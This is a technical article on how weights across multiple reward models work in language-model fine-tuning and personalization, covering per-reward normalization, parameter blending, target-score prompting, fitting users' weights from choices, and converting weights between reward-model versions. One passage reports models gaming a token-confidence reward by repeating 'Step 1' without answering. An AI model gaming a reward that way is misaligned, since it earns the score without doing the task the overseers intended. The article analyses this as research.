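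The conditioned reward relaxed the length limit much more than changing the weight had. At equal weights, GDPO's accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1 to 57.7 per cent, and the share of its responses over the limit rose from 0.2 to 12.3 per cent. GRPO's accuracy rose less, to 53.3 per cent, and 29.2 per cent of its responses were over the limit.

Liu and colleagues then repeated the four length weights and concluded that the model followed them more predictably. This is clearly true for GRPO, where the share of long responses rose from 29.2 to 38.3, 43.8 and 51.2 per cent as the weight fell. For GDPO, nearly all of the change came with the first reduction, to a weight of 0.75, which raised the share from 12.3 to 31.9 per cent. The next two reductions raised it only to 32.1 and 32.8 per cent. Someone using that model could expect little difference between length weights of 0.75 and 0.25.

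### A different effective weight for every prompt

GDPO's second step can be written in terms of the raw rewards:

A_sum = Σ (w_i / σ_i(x)) · r_i − c(x)

The term c(x) collects the group means. It is a shift that depends only on the prompt, so it cancels. By the rescaling rule, the effective weight of reward i is w_i/σ_i(x), which depends on how widely that reward varies among the responses to prompt x.

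Suppose the nominal weights are 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on harmlessness, and the model answers one question about a drug dose and another about a recipe:

| Prompt | Spread of helpfulness | Spread of harmlessness | Effective weights | Helpfulness that offsets one point of harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug dose | 1 | 2 | 0.7, 0.15 | 0.21 points |
| Recipe | 1 | 0.1 | 0.7, 3.0 | 4.3 points |

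A point of harmlessness counts 20 times as much in the recipe as in the medical answer. Few users who set a slider to 0.3 would expect this. To keep harmlessness's share of the training signal the same for both prompts, the normalization has to discount harmlessness where the responses differ most in it.

This can help if the reward model's scale varies for no good reason, for example because the model exaggerates differences on medical questions. But if its points are accurate log-odds, a narrow spread means that annotators see little difference between the responses. They would choose the better of two recipes that differ by 0.1 points only 52 per cent of the time.

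The effective weights also change during training, because σ_i(x) depends on the responses that the current model writes. If the model learns to give uniformly harmless answers, the spread of harmlessness scores shrinks and a one-point difference in harmlessness counts for more. The effective weights that shape the finished model therefore vary by prompt and by training step. There may be no single weight vector on the raw rewards that would have produced the same model.

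Normalization also amplifies noise when a reward model's scores have a small spread and the differences are mostly error. Suppose all the recipe answers are equally harmless, but their harmlessness scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of 0.1 because of differences in wording. Helpfulness scores reflect real differences and have a standard deviation of 1, and the two weights are equal. If the raw scores are added, the training signal has a correlation of 0.995 with helpfulness. Normalizing each reward separately makes the random variation ten times larger, so noise accounts for half the variance in the signal and the correlation falls to 0.71.

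This follows from the formula, and neither the MO-GRPO nor the GDPO experiments isolate it. Ichihara and colleagues add 0.0001 to each standard deviation in their code, which prevents division by zero but barely changes a standard deviation of 0.1. A larger constant would limit the noise, but it would be in the reward's units, so rescaling the reward would again change its effective weight.

### Equal influence is a design choice

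Separate normalization with equal weights gives two rewards the same correlation with the training signal. Whether a user wants that is a separate matter, as a test on general instructions shows. Ichihara and colleagues combined a reward model for response quality with a score for how close each response came to a reference length. The quality model tends to favour long responses, so the two rewards conflict. With Qwen, the results were:

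| Training | Quality | Length score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.55 | 0.42 |
| GRPO | 5.81 | 0.36 |
| GRPO without the division | 6.24 | 0.34 |
| MO-GRPO | 5.51 | 0.44 |

MO-GRPO left the model almost where it started, which Ichihara and colleagues consider the right outcome when both rewards matter. A user who cares mainly about quality might accept a drop of 0.08 in the length score for a gain of 0.69 in quality, and would then prefer GRPO without the division. We can't tell from the spreads of the two rewards which user is typical. Ichihara and colleagues acknowledge that equal weights fit poorly when priorities differ, as with safety and style, or when one reward model is less reliable than another. They suggest adding weights after the normalization but leave the choice of weights to later work.

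Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026) also tested separate normalization in *Two is better than one*. They trained language models on mathematics problems without giving them the correct answers. One reward measured how many of a model's seven answers to a problem agreed. The other measured how confident the model was in each token it wrote, on a scale that depends on the size of its vocabulary. When they added the rewards before normalizing, accuracy suffered, and the confidence reward affected the parameter updates about ten times as much as the agreement reward did. This supports the claim that a reward can dominate merely because of its scale.

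Normalizing the rewards separately helped, but the model still deteriorated after about 240 training steps. A model can earn the confidence reward by repeating a predictable phrase, and no rescaling can remove this flaw. Models trained on confidence alone repeated "Step 1" and never gave an answer. When normalization gives the rewards equal influence, a reward with this flaw counts as much as a better one. Keeping training stable for the full 340 steps required an additional penalty on the 2 per cent of tokens that contributed most to the collapse.

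This system's settings also show how easily weights can be misread. The listed weights are 0.5 for agreement, 0.5 for confidence and 0.1 for using the required format. Each 0.5 multiplies a normalized reward, but the 0.1 multiplies a raw score, which Joarder and colleagues add to the agreement reward before normalizing the sum. If all seven responses have the same agreement score and only some have the right format, normalization scales the 0.1 difference up to the usual range of a normalized reward, and formatting then has the whole weight of 0.5. Joarder and colleagues kept the two main weights at 0.5 throughout, so their results don't show whether changing them would have had the intended effect.

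### Weights that blend model parameters

In a comparison by Yang and colleagues that covered five weightings of two rewards, training a separate model for each weighting took 1,477 hours of GPU time. Rewarded soups, the parameter-averaging method of Rame and colleagues, took 623 hours. It blends one specialist model per reward:

θ = λ₁θ₁ + λ₂θ₂ + … + λ_N θ_N

Here θ_i is the list of parameters of the specialist for reward i, and the coefficients λ_i sum to one. A user's weights of 0.7 and 0.3 can serve as these coefficients, but they then multiply parameters instead of rewards. Once the specialists are trained, rescaling a reward does not change the blend that a given λ produces. The effect of each coefficient still depends on how its specialist was trained. If training moved one specialist much further from the common starting model than the other, a coefficient of 0.3 may change behaviour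 more when applied to that specialist.

Rame and colleagues work out how the coefficients relate to weights on rewards in a simple case. Suppose each reward is highest at its own specialist and falls with the square of the distance from it:

R_i(θ) = R_i(θ_i) − η_i · ‖θ − θ_i‖²

The number η_i is the reward's curvature, which determines how quickly it falls. To maximize a weighted sum of rewards with weights μ_i, the developer should set each blend weight λ_i in proportion to μ_i·η_i. If the curvatures are 1 and 3, the optimal blend for equal reward weights is 0.25 and 0.75, while an equal blend is optimal for reward weights of 0.75 and 0.25. The reward weights and blend weights agree only when the curvatures are equal.

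Rescaling a reward multiplies its curvature by the same factor, so a given blend then corresponds to different reward weights. If the developer also retrains the specialist on the rescaled reward with the same β, the specialist changes too, because doubling a single reward has the same effect as halving β.

In practice a reward may fall quickly when some parameters change and slowly when others do. No single λ is then exactly right, but Rame and colleagues bound the resulting loss. Suppose two rewards have equal weights and each specialist leads the other by the same margin on its own reward. If the two rewards' curvatures differ by at most a factor of 2 for every parameter, the best blend falls short of the best possible model by at most about 3 per cent of that margin. For a factor of 10, the limit is 17 per cent.

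For image captions scored by two measures of word overlap, Rame and colleagues rescaled both rewards so that the starting model scored 1 and the worst model scored 0. Using the reward weights directly as blending coefficients then came close to the best available result. In blends of two image generators, each trained on a different measure of visual appeal, giving the second generator 10 or 20 per cent of the blend improved both measures. A user who read those coefficients as priorities would have expected the score on the first measure to fall.

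### Weights that request target scores

Rewards-in-Context, the method of Yang and colleagues, uses a single language model and took 153 hours in the same comparison. The reward models first score every response in the training data, and the researchers convert each reward to z-scores. They then write each response's scores, rounded to one decimal place, into its prompt and train the language model to reproduce the response, so the model learns what kind of response goes with each combination of scores. Later rounds add responses that the model wrote for demanding combinations.

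To use the model, a developer writes the desired scores into the prompt. A rule converts the user's weights into those scores. With N rewards, the rule that Yang and colleagues use for their main results is:

- if w_i is at least 1/N, request the highest value of reward i in the training data;
- if w_i is below 1/N, request the value that lies a fraction N·w_i of the way from the lowest to the highest.

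With two rewards, weights of 0.3 and 0.7 set the targets at 60 per cent of the first reward's range and the maximum of the second. Equal weights set both targets at the maximum. Raising the second weight from 0.7 to 0.9 leaves the second target at the maximum and lowers the first from 60 to 20 per cent. Once a weight passes 0.5, increasing it only lowers the target for the other reward.

Yang and colleagues derive this rule from a family of optimization problems, and other members of the family give different targets. The same weights of 0.3 and 0.7 can mean:

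| Rule | Target for reward 1 | Target for reward 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight as a share of the range | 30% | 70% |
| Weights divided by √(w₁² + w₂²) | 39% | 92% |
| Rule used in the main results | 60% | 100% |

The last two rules performed almost equally well, and both reached better combinations of rewards than the first. A developer could therefore switch between those two for technical reasons and see similar overall results, even though every user's saved weights would then specify different scores.

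None of these rules specifies how much of one reward to give up for a gain in another. Under a weighted sum, a loss in one reward is acceptable whenever the gain in the other is large enough, but a target stays the same however much of the other reward is lost in reaching it. The target may also be unreachable, since perhaps no response scores the maximum on both rewards. In a test with one reward, requests for higher scores produced responses that scored higher on average, but this doesn't show what the model does when two requests conflict.

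Rescaling a reward does not change the targets if the researchers recalculate the z-scores, but an extreme response can still change the targets. Suppose the first reward's z-scores run from −3 to 3, and a weight of 0.3 sets the target 60 per cent of the way up the range, at 0.6, which is slightly above average. If one broken response in a large dataset scores −13, the range becomes 16 points wide and the same weight sets the target at −3.4, which is below every score in the data except that of the broken response.

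## Inferring one person's weights from their choices

Weighted sums, blended models and target scores all need someone to supply the weights, and a user has no obvious way to decide between 0.7 and 0.6. A developer can instead show the user pairs of responses, record the choices, and calculate the weights that best explain them. With enough well-chosen pairs, the fitted weights show how the user trades one reward against another. But their size also depends on how reliably the user chooses, and some popular methods don't separate that reliability from the trade-offs.

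### From choices to coefficients

The basic procedure has four steps:

1. Collect pairs of responses to the same prompts, and score every response with each reward model.
2. Show the user each pair and record which response they choose.
3. For each pair, subtract response B's scores from response A's to get a difference d_i for each reward.
4. Find the coefficients u_i that make the recorded choices most likely under the formula below.

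P(user chooses A) = σ(u₁d₁ + u₂d₂ + … + u_N d_N)

This is the Bradley-Terry model again, but the reward models are now fixed and only the coefficients are unknown. Estimating them is logistic regression, which any statistics package can do almost instantly. Shifts in reward that depend only on the prompt cancel when one response's score is subtracted from the other's, so they don't affect the result.

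The detailed answer about the locked door leads by 1.5 points on helpfulness and trails by 2.5 on harmlessness. A user who chooses it provides some evidence that u₁/u₂ is above 1.67, the ratio at which the two answers tie. If the detailed answer had led on both rewards, we would have learned little about the trade-off from the choice. The conflicts between the rewards also have to vary across comparisons. If response A always led by one point on helpfulness and trailed by one on harmlessness, the data would determine only u₁ − u₂. Coefficients of (4, 1) and (3, 0) would fit equally well, since both predict that the user picks A 95 per cent of the time.

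### The same trade-off with different consistency

Suppose the fit gives one user coefficients of (4, 1) and another (0.8, 0.2). Both users have the same exchange rate, with one point of helpfulness offsetting four points of harmlessness. But the first user would choose the detailed answer 97 per cent of the time and the second only 67 per cent. This is a difference in choice consistency, which is how reliably a person picks the option that their own trade-offs favour.

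We can separate the two by writing each coefficient as u_i = c·w_i, where the weights w_i sum to one and c measures consistency. Both users then have weights of 0.8 and 0.2, with c at 5 for the first and 1 for the second. Someone who compared the raw coefficients might conclude that the first user cares five times as much about helpfulness. Averaging raw coefficients also gives more consistent users more influence. For example, the average of (4, 1) and (0.2, 0.8) is (2.1, 0.9), which gives weights of 0.7 and 0.3. Converting each user's coefficients to weights before averaging gives 0.5 and 0.5.

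*Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models* (Hess and Train, 2017) explains low consistency as the influence of factors that the model leaves out. If no reward model measures humour, a user who chooses mainly by humour will have small coefficients on helpfulness and harmlessness, however carefully they choose. Adding a humour reward could make the same user look much more consistent.

Consistency also affects how many answers a developer needs. Suppose the reward differences are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. After 40 answers, a standard large-sample approximation gives a 95 per cent interval for the helpfulness weight of about 0.65 to 1 for the user at (4, 1) and about 0.37 to 1 for the user at (0.8, 0.2). The developer therefore can't conclude from 40 answers that the second user puts more weight on helpfulness than on harmlessness.

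Researchers who study choices between products or travel routes have dealt with this confusion for decades, and they call the overall size of the coefficients "scale". Hess and Rose, in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?*, show that choices identify only the product of scale and preference. Researchers often fix the scale at one by convention, which doesn't mean that people are equally consistent. Hess and Rose cite a 1993 paper by Swait and Louviere as early work relating scale to something measurable, such as who is choosing or in what setting. A working paper by Davis, Burton and Kragt describes a similar model for two groups with the same preferences but different amounts of error in their choices. A developer could use this approach to test whether users choose less consistently between long responses, while keeping their exchange rate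 the same for all lengths.

Researchers disagree about how much of the variation between people is due to scale. In *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model*, Fiebig and colleagues (2010) discuss the view that much of the variation comes from all of a person's coefficients rising or falling together. Their model allows both scale and individual preferences to vary, and they compare it with simpler models on ten data sets. Hess and Rose reply that a better fit doesn't show that such a model has separated scale from preferences, because it may only be describing the range of coefficients more flexibly.

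Hess and Train give an example with energy-efficient appliances. Shoppers who respond strongly to rebates also tend to respond strongly to cheap loans, so both coefficients are large for the same people even if everyone is equally consistent. People who dislike borrowing but want rebates reduce this correlation. Only the combined correlation can be estimated from the data, and no statistical model can separate out the part that comes from scale.

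This dispute doesn't affect the exchange rate for a single user who has given enough answers, because dividing one coefficient by another cancels the scale. But we can't tell from the choices whether the user at (4, 1) cares more about both rewards than the other user does, or is just less influenced by everything else.

### What goes wrong when the weights must sum to one

*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) requires each user's weights to be non-negative and sum to one, and it doesn't fit a consistency parameter, c. It models a choice as σ(w·d), which in effect assumes that c equals 1 for everyone. If that assumption is wrong, the fit can compensate only by changing the balance between the weights.

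Suppose again that the reward differences are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and that the user's true coefficients are (4, 1). Even with unlimited data, the best weights under the constraint are then (1, 0), so the fit puts no weight on harmlessness although the user cares about it.

The constrained fit gives weights of (1, 0) because the user's choices are very decisive. The user's weighted difference, 4d₁ + d₂, has a standard deviation of 4.1. When the weights must sum to one, the standard deviation is 0.71 for equal weights, 0.82 for (0.8, 0.2) and 1 for (1, 0). Predictions can therefore become more decisive only if the weight is concentrated on one reward, and here that improves the fit more than the error in the trade-off between the rewards worsens it.

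We can check this by calculating how the average log-likelihood changes as weight moves from the second reward to the first. For normally distributed differences, the rate of change is:

(u₁ − u₂)·g(‖u‖) − (w₁ − w₂)·g(‖w‖)

Here ‖u‖ = √(u₁² + u₂²), and g(s) is the average slope of σ when its input is normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation s. The first term is 3 × 0.089 = 0.27 for coefficients of (4, 1), and the second is 1 × 0.207 = 0.21 at weights of (1, 0). The rate is still positive, so the fit would move further in that direction if negative weights were allowed.

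For users whose true weights are 0.8 and 0.2, the result depends on their consistency:

| Consistency c | True coefficients | Best weights that sum to one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (0.4, 0.1) | (0.66, 0.34) |
| 1 | (0.8, 0.2) | (0.80, 0.20) |
| 2 | (1.6, 0.4) | (0.99, 0.01) |
| 5 | (4, 1) | (1.00, 0.00) |

These four users want the same trade-off, but the least consistent one seems fairly balanced and the most consistent one seems to care only about helpfulness. Rescaling the rewards would change which users' weights are inferred correctly. If every score doubled, the true coefficients would halve, and the fit would be correct for the user with c = 2.

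The remedy is to include c in the model. A developer can estimate c and w together, or fit the coefficients without constraining their sum and then divide each by the sum. In the example, the second method recovers (4, 1), which gives a consistency of 5 and weights of 0.8 and 0.2. Dividing by the sum is safe only when no coefficient is negative. A user who prefers shorter answers may have a negative coefficient on length, and the sum could then be close to zero. Reporting each coefficient as a ratio to the coefficient of a reward the user clearly values is better in that case.

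Bose and colleagues learn their reward functions at the same time as the users' weights, so training can scale the rewards until c = 1 roughly fits the typical user. But all users share those reward functions, so no single scale can fit both a very consistent user and an erratic one.

### Penalties, priors and units

With only ten or fifteen answers, some set of coefficients can easily predict all of a user's choices correctly. Doubling those coefficients makes the same choices even more likely, so an unconstrained fit increases them without limit. Developers therefore add a penalty on large coefficients or, equivalently, a prior, which is an assumption, made before seeing any choices, about which coefficients are plausible.

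*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings et al., 2025) presents PReF, a method that subtracts (β/2)·(u₁² + … + u_N²) from the log-likelihood. Here β sets the strength of the penalty on the coefficients and is unrelated to the KL penalty. The penalized estimates depend on the rewards' units. If a reward's scores are divided by 10, its coefficient must be ten times larger to produce the same predictions, which makes its squared penalty 100 times larger.

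Suppose a user's true coefficients are (1, 1), the reward differences are independent and normal with a standard deviation of 1, and β is 1. If 15 answers follow the expected pattern, the penalty shrinks both coefficients to about 0.65, and the exchange rate remains one to one. If the first reward's scores are then divided by 10, the fitted coefficients in the original units become 0.03 and 0.61, giving weights of 0.04 and 0.96. The first reward now seems hardly to matter, although the user's choices are the same. The distortion fades slowly as answers accumulate, and with 1,500 answers the weights are still 0.43 and 0.57.

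A developer can reduce the problem by dividing each reward by the standard deviation of its differences before fitting, then converting the coefficients back to the original units. The penalty then treats a typical difference in each reward alike. This is a reasonable starting assumption when the developer knows nothing else about the user, but it strongly affects the result when there are only a few answers.

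MORAL, the method of Peschl and colleagues, instead starts with a uniform prior over all non-negative weight vectors of length at most one, where length means √(w₁² + w₂² + …). After each answer, it multiplies the probability of every weight vector by the Bradley-Terry probability of that answer and rescales the result. It then trains on the average of the updated distribution.

The size of the rewards determines how far one answer can shift this distribution. Suppose response A leads by one point on the first reward and trails by one on the second, and the user picks A. That choice multiplies the plausibility of weights (0.6, 0.4) relative to (0.4, 0.6) by only 1.22. If all the rewards were 50 times larger, the factor would be about 22,000, and one mistaken click could eliminate weights that the user actually holds. MORAL's normalization is meant to reduce this risk. If the rewards are very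 small, the limit on the weight vector's length prevents the model from representing a decisive user. The limit is less harmful than a fixed sum, though, because the best single fit of length one for the user at (4, 1) is (0.97, 0.24), which preserves the four-to-one ratio.

Peschl and colleagues tested MORAL with simulated people in grid worlds. In one, an agent could rescue six lost people or spend time putting out a fire. The simulated person always preferred the run that saved more people and used time at the fire only to break ties. After 25 comparisons, MORAL's agent saved 5.76 people on average and spent 40 of its 75 steps on the fire. A method that learned a single reward from 1,000 comparisons saved almost as many people, 5.62, but spent only 12 steps on the fire. That method also lacked the ready-made firefighting reward that MORAL used.

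The test shows that the method can find suitable behaviour from few answers. It does not show that the method recovers someone's true weights, because the simulated person followed a rule that fits many weight vectors. A run lasts only 75 steps, which limits the time at the fire, so any positive weights that favour rescues strongly enough would produce the same choices. In a second grid world, the simulated person preferred runs whose mix of deliveries, help and cleaning was closest to a target ratio, and closeness to a ratio is not a weighted sum. When Peschl and colleagues replaced a tenth of the answers in that world with random ones, the agent's behaviour moved sharply away from the targets.

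### When the rewards are learned too

The methods so far start with named rewards such as helpfulness. PReF and LoRe instead use many people's choices to learn a set of reward functions, called base functions, and a weight vector for each person. For a new user, the developer keeps the base functions fixed and fits only the weights, which takes far fewer answers than training a whole reward model.

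The choices don't determine a unique set of base functions. If φ(x, y) is the list of base scores, λ is a user's weight vector and R is any invertible matrix, then:

λᵀφ(x, y) = (R^(−T)λ)ᵀ(Rφ(x, y))

Replacing the base functions φ with Rφ and the weights λ with R^(−T)λ does not change any predicted choice. Shenfeld and colleagues point this out when they explain why training PReF was unstable.

A small example shows what this does to the weights. Suppose the base functions are helpfulness h and harmlessness s, and two users have weights of (0.7, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.7). Another training run might learn h and the total t = h + s instead:

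| User | Reward in terms of h and s | Same reward in terms of h and t |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.7h + 0.3s | 0.4h + 0.3t |
| Second | 0.3h + 0.7s | −0.4h + 0.7t |

The second user's weight on helpfulness has changed from 0.3 to −0.4, although the helpfulness function and the user's preferences are the same. The weight is negative because t already includes more helpfulness than this user wants. The meaning of a weight on a learned function therefore depends on the other functions in the set.

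Restrictions on the weights reduce this freedom but don't remove it. PReF's penalty on squared weights discourages stretching the weights, but rotation doesn't change the sum of their squares, so the penalty is the same for every rotated version. LoRe's sum-to-one rule excludes the example in the table. But if every user's first weight lies between 0.3 and 0.7, the base functions 0.7h + 0.3s and 0.3h + 0.7s work just as well as h and s, and the new weights still satisfy the rule. A user with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 on h and s has weights of 0.75 and 0.25 on the new functions.

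### How well the learned methods predict choices

Shenfeld and colleagues first trained PReF on simulated users. They defined seven attributes, such as length and formality, gave each of 84 users two preferred traits, and had a language model choose responses for them. They then tested the learned functions on 28 volunteers, who each compared 30 pairs of responses. They used the first 15 comparisons to fit each volunteer's weights. In the other 15, volunteers chose between GPT-4o's usual answer and a version adapted to their fitted weights. They chose the adapted version 67 per cent of the time (95 per cent confidence interval: 57.4 to 76.6 per cent).

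This is good evidence that people liked the adapted responses, but weaker evidence that the fitted weights were right for each person. The adaptation may have added something that most people enjoy. Showing volunteers responses adapted to somebody else's weights would help separate the two explanations.

PReF also picks the pairs to show, choosing those whose outcome is most uncertain given the answers so far. In simulations, 15 answers to such pairs were as useful as more than 40 answers to random ones. Shenfeld and colleagues tested the method on PRISM, a collection of feedback from about 1,500 people on their conversations with language models. PReF needs several people's choices on the same prompt, which PRISM doesn't provide, so the researchers added simulated choices. With ten answers per user, a language-model judge preferred the personalized responses to the ordinary ones 80.2 per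 cent of the time. Responses based on participants' own written instructions won 61.9 per cent of the time.

Bose and colleagues measured how often LoRe predicted which of two responses a person would prefer. They compared it with an ordinary Bradley-Terry model that treats all users alike. For people whose data had played no part in training the base functions, the results were:

| Data | Answers per new user | One model for everyone | LoRe |
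|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, very diverse simulated users | 9 | 86.4% | 93.3% |
| PersonalLLM, least diverse simulated users | 9 | 93.1% | 96.1% |
| Summaries of Reddit posts, human annotators | 50 | 64.3% | 66.7% |
| PRISM, human participants | About 4 | 61.0% | 71.0% |

Each simulated user had weights on ten existing reward models and always preferred the response with the highest weighted score to the one with the lowest. The most diverse users put at least 99 per cent of their weight, on average, on a single reward model, and even the least diverse put at least 55 per cent on one. The sum-to-one error pushes weights towards a single reward, so it would do little harm to users whose weights are already concentrated on one. The test therefore doesn't show how LoRe would treat a consistent user with balanced priorities.

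The large gain on PRISM has not held up in later comparisons. Two papers from 2026 reran LoRe on new PRISM users alongside their own methods:

| Study | One model for everyone | LoRe | The study's own new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bose and colleagues | 61.0% | 71.0% | LoRe itself |
| *One Adapts to Any* | 64.2% | 63.1% | 64.9% |
| *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization* | 60.2% | 59.7% | 61.6% |

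The differences may come from tuning, data splits or the underlying language models. But in both reruns LoRe did slightly worse than a model with no personalization, and the new methods improved on that model by only 0.7 and 1.4 percentage points.

*One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta Reward Modeling, which starts each new user from a shared weight vector and adjusts it with a single training step. Training chooses the starting weights so that this one step works well for many people. When Cai and colleagues instead fitted each user's weights independently, accuracy on new PRISM users fell to 63.1 per cent, below that of a single model for everyone. With only a few answers, a person's estimated weights are likely to stay close to the shared starting point, so they describe the population as well as the individual.

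A reward's units also affect the plain gradient step in the paper's equations. Dividing a reward by 10 makes the change in its coefficient ten times smaller, and each unit of that coefficient then has a tenth of the effect on the score. The step therefore changes that reward's contribution to the score only a hundredth as much, the same factor as with the squared penalty.

*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) represents a user by a probability distribution instead of a single point. A network computes this distribution from the user's answers, and it narrows as answers accumulate. Each base function also has a distribution, and the function gets more weight the closer its distribution is to the user's, with the weights summing to one. New users need no separate fitting. With one answer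 from each new user, the method was 1.9 percentage points more accurate on PRISM than its closest competitor.

The method also makes less confident predictions when the base functions disagree about a pair. It divides the weighted difference by √(1 + πv/8), where v is the weighted variance of the base functions' differences. Suppose one function scores response A 3 points above B, another scores B 1 point above A, and the weights are equal. The weighted difference is 1 and v is 4, so the predicted chance of choosing A falls from 73 to 65 per cent. On PRISM, the predicted probabilities matched the actual choices better than the Bradley-Terry model's did, with an average error of 0.027 compared with 0.084.

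This adjustment doesn't replace a consistency parameter, because it depends on the pair and the weights, not on how reliably the user chooses. A user who values two qualities equally may still choose decisively when they conflict. The formula makes such choices look uncertain, which could also lead training to put that user's weight on one function.

### Accurate predictions from the wrong weights

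Predictive accuracy is a weak test of whether the weights are correct. Like the accuracy of a reward model, it depends only on which response scores higher, so it doesn't change if we multiply all of a user's coefficients by five, or if we change the base functions and adjust the weights to compensate.

A wrong exchange rate may reduce accuracy only slightly. When reward differences are independent and equally spread, two weight vectors disagree on a share of pairs equal to the angle between them divided by 180 degrees. The angle between (0.8, 0.2) and (1, 0) is 14 degrees, so they pick the same response in 92 per cent of pairs. They disagree mostly on pairs the user finds nearly tied. A fit that wrongly gives harmlessness no weight could therefore do well on an accuracy test, but a language model trained on it would get no reward for avoiding harmful responses.

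To check what their base functions measured, Shenfeld and colleagues showed GPT-4 the highest- and lowest-scoring responses for each one and asked for a label. Some of the labels, such as "Informal vs. Formal", closely matched the attributes used to create the simulated users, which suggests that the functions captured real differences between responses. But the labels apply only to this set of functions. Another set could predict exactly the same choices but score different responses highest and lowest, and so receive different labels.

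## Carrying weights over to a new reward model or another user

A user's fitted weights often outlast the reward models behind them. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on chat models in production, describes retraining the reward model on each new batch of preference data and naming the versions by date. NVIDIA deprecated the hosted version of its *nemotron-4-340b-reward*, which rates responses on five attributes, so developers who relied on it have had to look for a replacement. When the reward model changes, a developer can ask every user to start again, copy the old weights, or convert them. Conversion requires nothing from users, but it works only if the new scores measure the same qualities on a different scale.

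### A procedure for replacing a reward model

1. Generate several responses to each of a few hundred prompts with the current language model. Score them all with the old and new versions of every reward model.
2. For each version, subtract each prompt's mean score. Then fit a line through zero that predicts the new values from the old ones. Its slope is the scale factor a_i.
3. Check whether the slope is the same for small and large differences.
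4. Check whether the new scores still follow the same quality.
5. If every reward passes both checks, divide each weight by its a_i. If not, refit the weights to the user's recorded choices.
6. Test the result on choices that played no part in the fitting.

Step 2 subtracts the prompt means because the two versions can differ in how high they score all the answers to a prompt. Suppose the old version gives two answers about a door 5 and 6, and two answers about a recipe −2 and −1. The new version gives the door answers 1 and 3, and the recipe answers 0 and 2. Every difference within a prompt has doubled, so the right slope is 2. Fitting one line to all four answers without subtracting the means gives a slope of 0.18.

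Random error in the old scores also lowers the slope. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained small reward models several times with the same configuration, the copies ranked 15 to 19 per cent of within-prompt pairs in opposite orders. For normally distributed scores, that means a correlation of 0.83 to 0.89. If two copies had equally spread scores, the slope would equal this correlation instead of 1. If all the rewards are equally noisy, the error cancels when the weights are rescaled to sum to one. But if the old and new versions correlate at 0.95 for helpfulness and 0.80 for harmlessness, the converted weights give harmlessness about 19 per cent too much relative to helpfulness. Using the ratio of the two within-prompt spreads as a_i avoids this, provided that both versions are about equally noisy.

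For step 4, *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) offers a measure called EPIC. It removes potential shaping, which for a single response is a shift that depends only on the prompt, and then compares the rewards by their correlation ρ. *STARC* (2023) gives the distance as √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for rewards that differ only in scale and 1 for exact opposites. Even the retrained copies above would be 0.23 to 0.29 apart, so a developer should compare the distance between the old and new versions with the distance between two copies of the old one. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) notes that learned rewards become inaccurate outside their training distribution, which is a reason to test with ordinary responses rather than odd ones written for the purpose.

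The overall correlation can be high even when scores have changed for a small group of prompts. For example, if the new harmlessness model now penalizes all medical advice, but only 3 per cent of the prompts are medical, the correlation may barely drop. Repeating steps 2 to 4 for each topic and reading the responses on which the versions disagree most would reveal such a change.

Step 6 needs more choices than one user can usually supply. With ten held-out choices and an accuracy near 75 per cent, the standard error is 14 percentage points. The scale factors depend only on the reward models, so a developer can test them on all users together. Ten choices from each of 500 users reduce the standard error to about 0.6 points. The developer should compare the predicted probabilities as well as the accuracy, because a moderately wrong exchange rate changes the predicted winner in only a few comparisons.

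Average accuracy can also hide many individual changes. In *Heirloom*, Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) studied phones whose language models have adapters, small sets of extra parameters trained on the owner's history. When they copied each adapter onto a refreshed version of the same language model, accuracy at tagging films fell by 7.2 points, but the new model got wrong 23 per cent of the items that the old one had got right. Gains on other items offset some of those losses. A developer who converts weights can likewise measure the share of the old system's correct predictions that the new system misses.

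### Converting weights of 0.7 and 0.3

Suppose the new helpfulness model doubles every within-prompt difference and the new harmlessness model halves it. By the rescaling rule, the helpfulness weight changes from 0.7 to 0.7/2 = 0.35 and the harmlessness weight from 0.3 to 0.3/0.5 = 0.60. If the weights have to sum to one, they become 0.37 and 0.63. The new weights describe the same trade-offs as the old ones, even though the larger weight is now on harmlessness instead of helpfulness.

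The table shows two comparisons before and after the change. In the locked-door pair, the detailed answer leads by 1.5 old points on helpfulness and trails by 2.5 on harmlessness. In the other pair, response A leads by 1 old point on helpfulness and trails by 4 on harmlessness.

| Reward models and weights | Detailed answer's lead | Response A's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Old models, 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.30 | −0.50 |
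| New models, copied weights of 0.7 and 0.3 | 1.73 | 0.80 |
| New models, converted weights of 0.35 and 0.60 | 0.30 | −0.50 |
| New models, converted weights of 0.37 and 0.63 | 0.32 | −0.53 |

Copying the weights makes response A win, although the user would have preferred B. The winner of the locked-door pair stays the same. If the old differences in helpfulness and harmlessness were independent and equally spread, copied weights would pick the wrong response in about one in ten pairs. The leads in the last row are slightly larger because the weights now sum to one, and multiplying β by 1.05 cancels the increase.

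### Published weights for two reward models

NVIDIA published weights in 2024 for two reward models that learned the same five attributes from the same data. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, describe the data, about 10,000 prompts with two responses each, which annotators rated from 0 to 4. NVIDIA's *Llama3-70B-SteerLM-RM* has 70 billion parameters and NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4-340B-Reward* has 340 billion. For users who want a single score, NVIDIA recommends these weights:

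| Attribute | 70-billion model | 340-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Correctness | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Coherence | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| Complexity | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Verbosity | −0.40 | −0.33 |

The weight on helpfulness is 81 per cent of the weight on correctness in the smaller model and 41 per cent in the larger one. Wang, Dong and colleagues searched for the weights that did best on RewardBench, a test of whether a reward model ranks pairs of responses correctly, so the difference doesn't reflect a change in anyone's priorities.

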